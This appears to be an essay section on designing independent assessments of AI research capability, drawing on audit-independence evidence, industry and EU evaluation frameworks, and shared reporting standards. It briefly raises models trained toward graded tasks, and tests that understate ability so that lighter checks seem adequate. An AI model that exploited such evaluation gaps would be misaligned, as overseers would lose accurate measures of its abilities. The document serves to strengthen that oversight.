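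Registered forecasts take little effort and could use existing records. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 35% of four- to eight-hour research tasks. If time horizons on that work double every four months and the curve relating success to task length keeps its shape, the success rate should be about 68% in October 2027. If they double every seven months, it should be about 54%. With 300 tasks, sampling error would usually be less than six percentage points, which is small enough to tell the two forecasts apart. OpenAI would have to keep the mix of tasks constant or reweight the results.

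### Three assessments with little in common

Suppose three teams want to know how much AI systems improved at research between October 2026 and October 2027, and they share as little as possible beyond that question.

| | Private test | Field audit | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | A government institute with its own testers | Statisticians from an audit firm | Economists at several universities |
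| Tasks | New, unpublished tasks from a random sample of university research projects | A random sample of jobs from two AI developers' records | Month-long projects that researchers choose before learning which model they will use |
| Models | The best public models from each date | Whatever agents the developers' staff were using at each date | Random assignment to the best public model from either date |
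| Judges | Experts who grade people and models on the same tasks | Outside engineers who don't know whether a person or an agent did the work | A panel that doesn't know who used which model |
| Result | How often models do better than the median person | How often the work is acceptable | How much better the projects with the newer model are |

None of the three teams uses METR's tasks, human completion times or logistic curve. Before collecting any data, each team registers what it would expect to find if improvement were fast and if it were slow. After finishing, it deposits its conclusion with an outside body before reading the other teams' conclusions. This prevents a team with an unusual result from quietly adjusting its analysis to match the others.

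Each design could expose a weakness in the others. If models did well in the private test but poorly in the field audit, the test tasks were probably tidier than company work. If both showed large gains but the randomised trial didn't, agents may have become better at work that wasn't holding researchers back. The trial would also avoid a problem METR encountered, because participants would have to commit to their projects before knowing which model they would get.

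The three assessments would still have much in common. Every model would come from the same few developers, and the field audit would rely on those developers' records. If developers had trained their models to do well at graded research tasks in general, the private test might overstate the models' ability even though its tasks were unpublished. All three assessments depend on human judges of research, who could share a prejudice for or against unfamiliar work even if they came from different disciplines. The assessments also measure only research ability, so agreement among them would not rule out other dangers.

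Their results would also be hard to combine, because a share of acceptable jobs and a difference in project quality have no common unit. The teams could compare the direction of change and whether each result was closer to its fast or slow forecast, but they couldn't average three doubling times.

### Who appoints and pays the assessor

Using different methods doesn't remove assessors' incentive to please whoever grants them access. The best-known experimental evidence on this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year trial in which the researchers randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors repeated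 some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less. The reforms were introduced together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed.

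AI developers still make most of the choices that the trial took away from factories. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says outside assessment has three functions. Confirmation checks the developer's own evaluations, for instance by rerunning them or reviewing the argument. Robustness means testing the developer's safety claims by methods the assessor chooses. Supplementation provides expertise or staff the developer lacks. The Forum says developers may bring in assessors at the times and depths they expect to be most informative. It calls for sustainable funding of assessors but doesn't propose a central pool or random assignment.

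The three functions differ greatly in their value as checks. METR's analysis of Anthropic's capability index was mainly confirmation, so it could expose a badly chosen trend line more easily than a faulty index. The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold, while models near one might also benefit from robustness testing. This is a sensible way to ration effort if assessors know how far a model is from the threshold. But if the shared tests understate a model's ability, the model will seem to need only confirmation, which is the check least likely to reveal the problem.

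European rules cover evaluators' access to models more than who appoints the evaluators. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI expects developers that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, object that the Code doesn't say what this means in practice. They propose three levels of access, from sending a model questions and reading its answers to inspecting its internal workings and retraining it. More access would help evaluators find dangerous abilities they now miss, but it wouldn't change who picks the evaluator.

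Some of the Gujarat remedies would be hard to copy. Random assignment requires a pool of roughly interchangeable auditors, and in autumn 2026 METR was the only evaluator with the highest level of access at Anthropic. Paying auditors for accuracy requires a true answer to compare with their reports. An inspector can get one for a chimney by measuring its emissions again, but nobody has a reliable way to measure autonomy.

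Random rechecks look easier to transfer. A second team could rerun a sample of an assessor's tests and regrade some transcripts without seeing the original marks. This would catch carelessness and favourable scoring, but not a fault in the test suite itself. Repeating the measurements in Gujarat would likewise have achieved little if every inspector's gauge had read too low.

### What separate methods cost

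Separate assessments require skilled testers as well as money. The Frontier Model Forum reports a continuing shortage of people who can draw out a model's full abilities and also know a risk area well. Three separate teams would need more of these people than one joint team, and each might get weaker staff. Recruiting statisticians, economists and engineers who have never worked on AI safety would ease the shortage and reduce shared assumptions, though they would need time to learn how AI agents fail.

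Evaluators may not get enough time to develop their own tests. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is too short to build and validate a new task suite, so evaluators on a short deadline tend to use whatever suite already exists. With more time, they can design tests for a particular model and repeat tests that gave doubtful results, but longer evaluations occupy the developer's staff and may delay a release. Evaluators can meet a short deadline with a suite prepared in advance, if someone pays for it before there is a model to test.

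Each additional evaluator also adds a security risk. Some useful forms of access reveal details of a model's size and architecture, and evaluators who work for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. A copy of a model without its usual safeguards could help with a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with controls common in other industries, such as temporary accounts and access limited to what each evaluator needs. Those controls could also support independence by keeping teams from seeing one another's files and copying the conclusions. But some tools for secure access are still slow or awkward. Secure enclaves, for example, require all parties to be online at the same time.

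Keeping teams apart can also introduce errors. Littlewood and colleagues recount that Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner because it would have meant restricting communication between software and system engineers, which Boeing considered an important defence against errors in the requirements. Evaluators who can't talk to a developer may similarly misread its data. A single contact person could answer factual questions and send each answer to every team, which would preserve some separation, but any mistake in those answers would then reach all the teams.

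Separate methods may also be less accurate individually, and spending the same money on one excellent suite might be better. Littlewood and colleagues found no clear answer to the equivalent question in software, because the published data couldn't show whether other methods would have achieved as much reliability for the same effort.

### Common standards and a shared core

Without common standards, readers may be unable to tell whether two assessments disagree. If one finds that a model finishes a working week's tasks and another that it fails half of its three-hour tasks, the difference could come from the tasks, the token budget, the people timed or the model version. The Frontier Model Forum says the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare, and wants shared evaluation frameworks and benchmarks. Charnock and colleagues add that developers and evaluators spend less time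 negotiating when they can follow an agreed protocol.

If every assessor used the same standard suite, their results would be comparable, but they would share the same blind spots and developers would have a stronger reason to train their models for the suite. Standards for how assessors work and report don't have these effects. AEF-1, a standard for external evaluations, sets minimum operating conditions of this kind, including enough technical access to assess the system. Assessors could also agree to report the exact model version, the token budget, the skills of the people they timed and the origin of each input, while still being free to choose their own tasks and analysis.

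A small set of common tasks would also help, if assessors kept its results separate from their main findings. For example, two assessors could run the same 30 tasks and each also use its own suite.

| Success on common tasks | Success on each assessor's own tasks | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 60% | 60% and 30% | The two suites contain different kinds of work or differ in difficulty |
| 60% and 30% | 60% and 30% | One assessor ran the model differently, perhaps with a weaker scaffold |
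| 60% and 60% | 60% and 60% | Neither problem is visible, though the suites may share a fault |

With only 30 tasks, a difference of a few percentage points would be meaningless, but a gap of 30 points should usually be noticeable. Without the common tasks, the first two cases would look identical.

Climate research already combines common experiments with separate models. In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, modelling centres run agreed simulations on their own models so that others can compare the results. The project didn't stop the centres from sharing code, and researchers later had to work out how the models were related. Autonomy assessors are few enough that they could still record how their assessments are related as they go.
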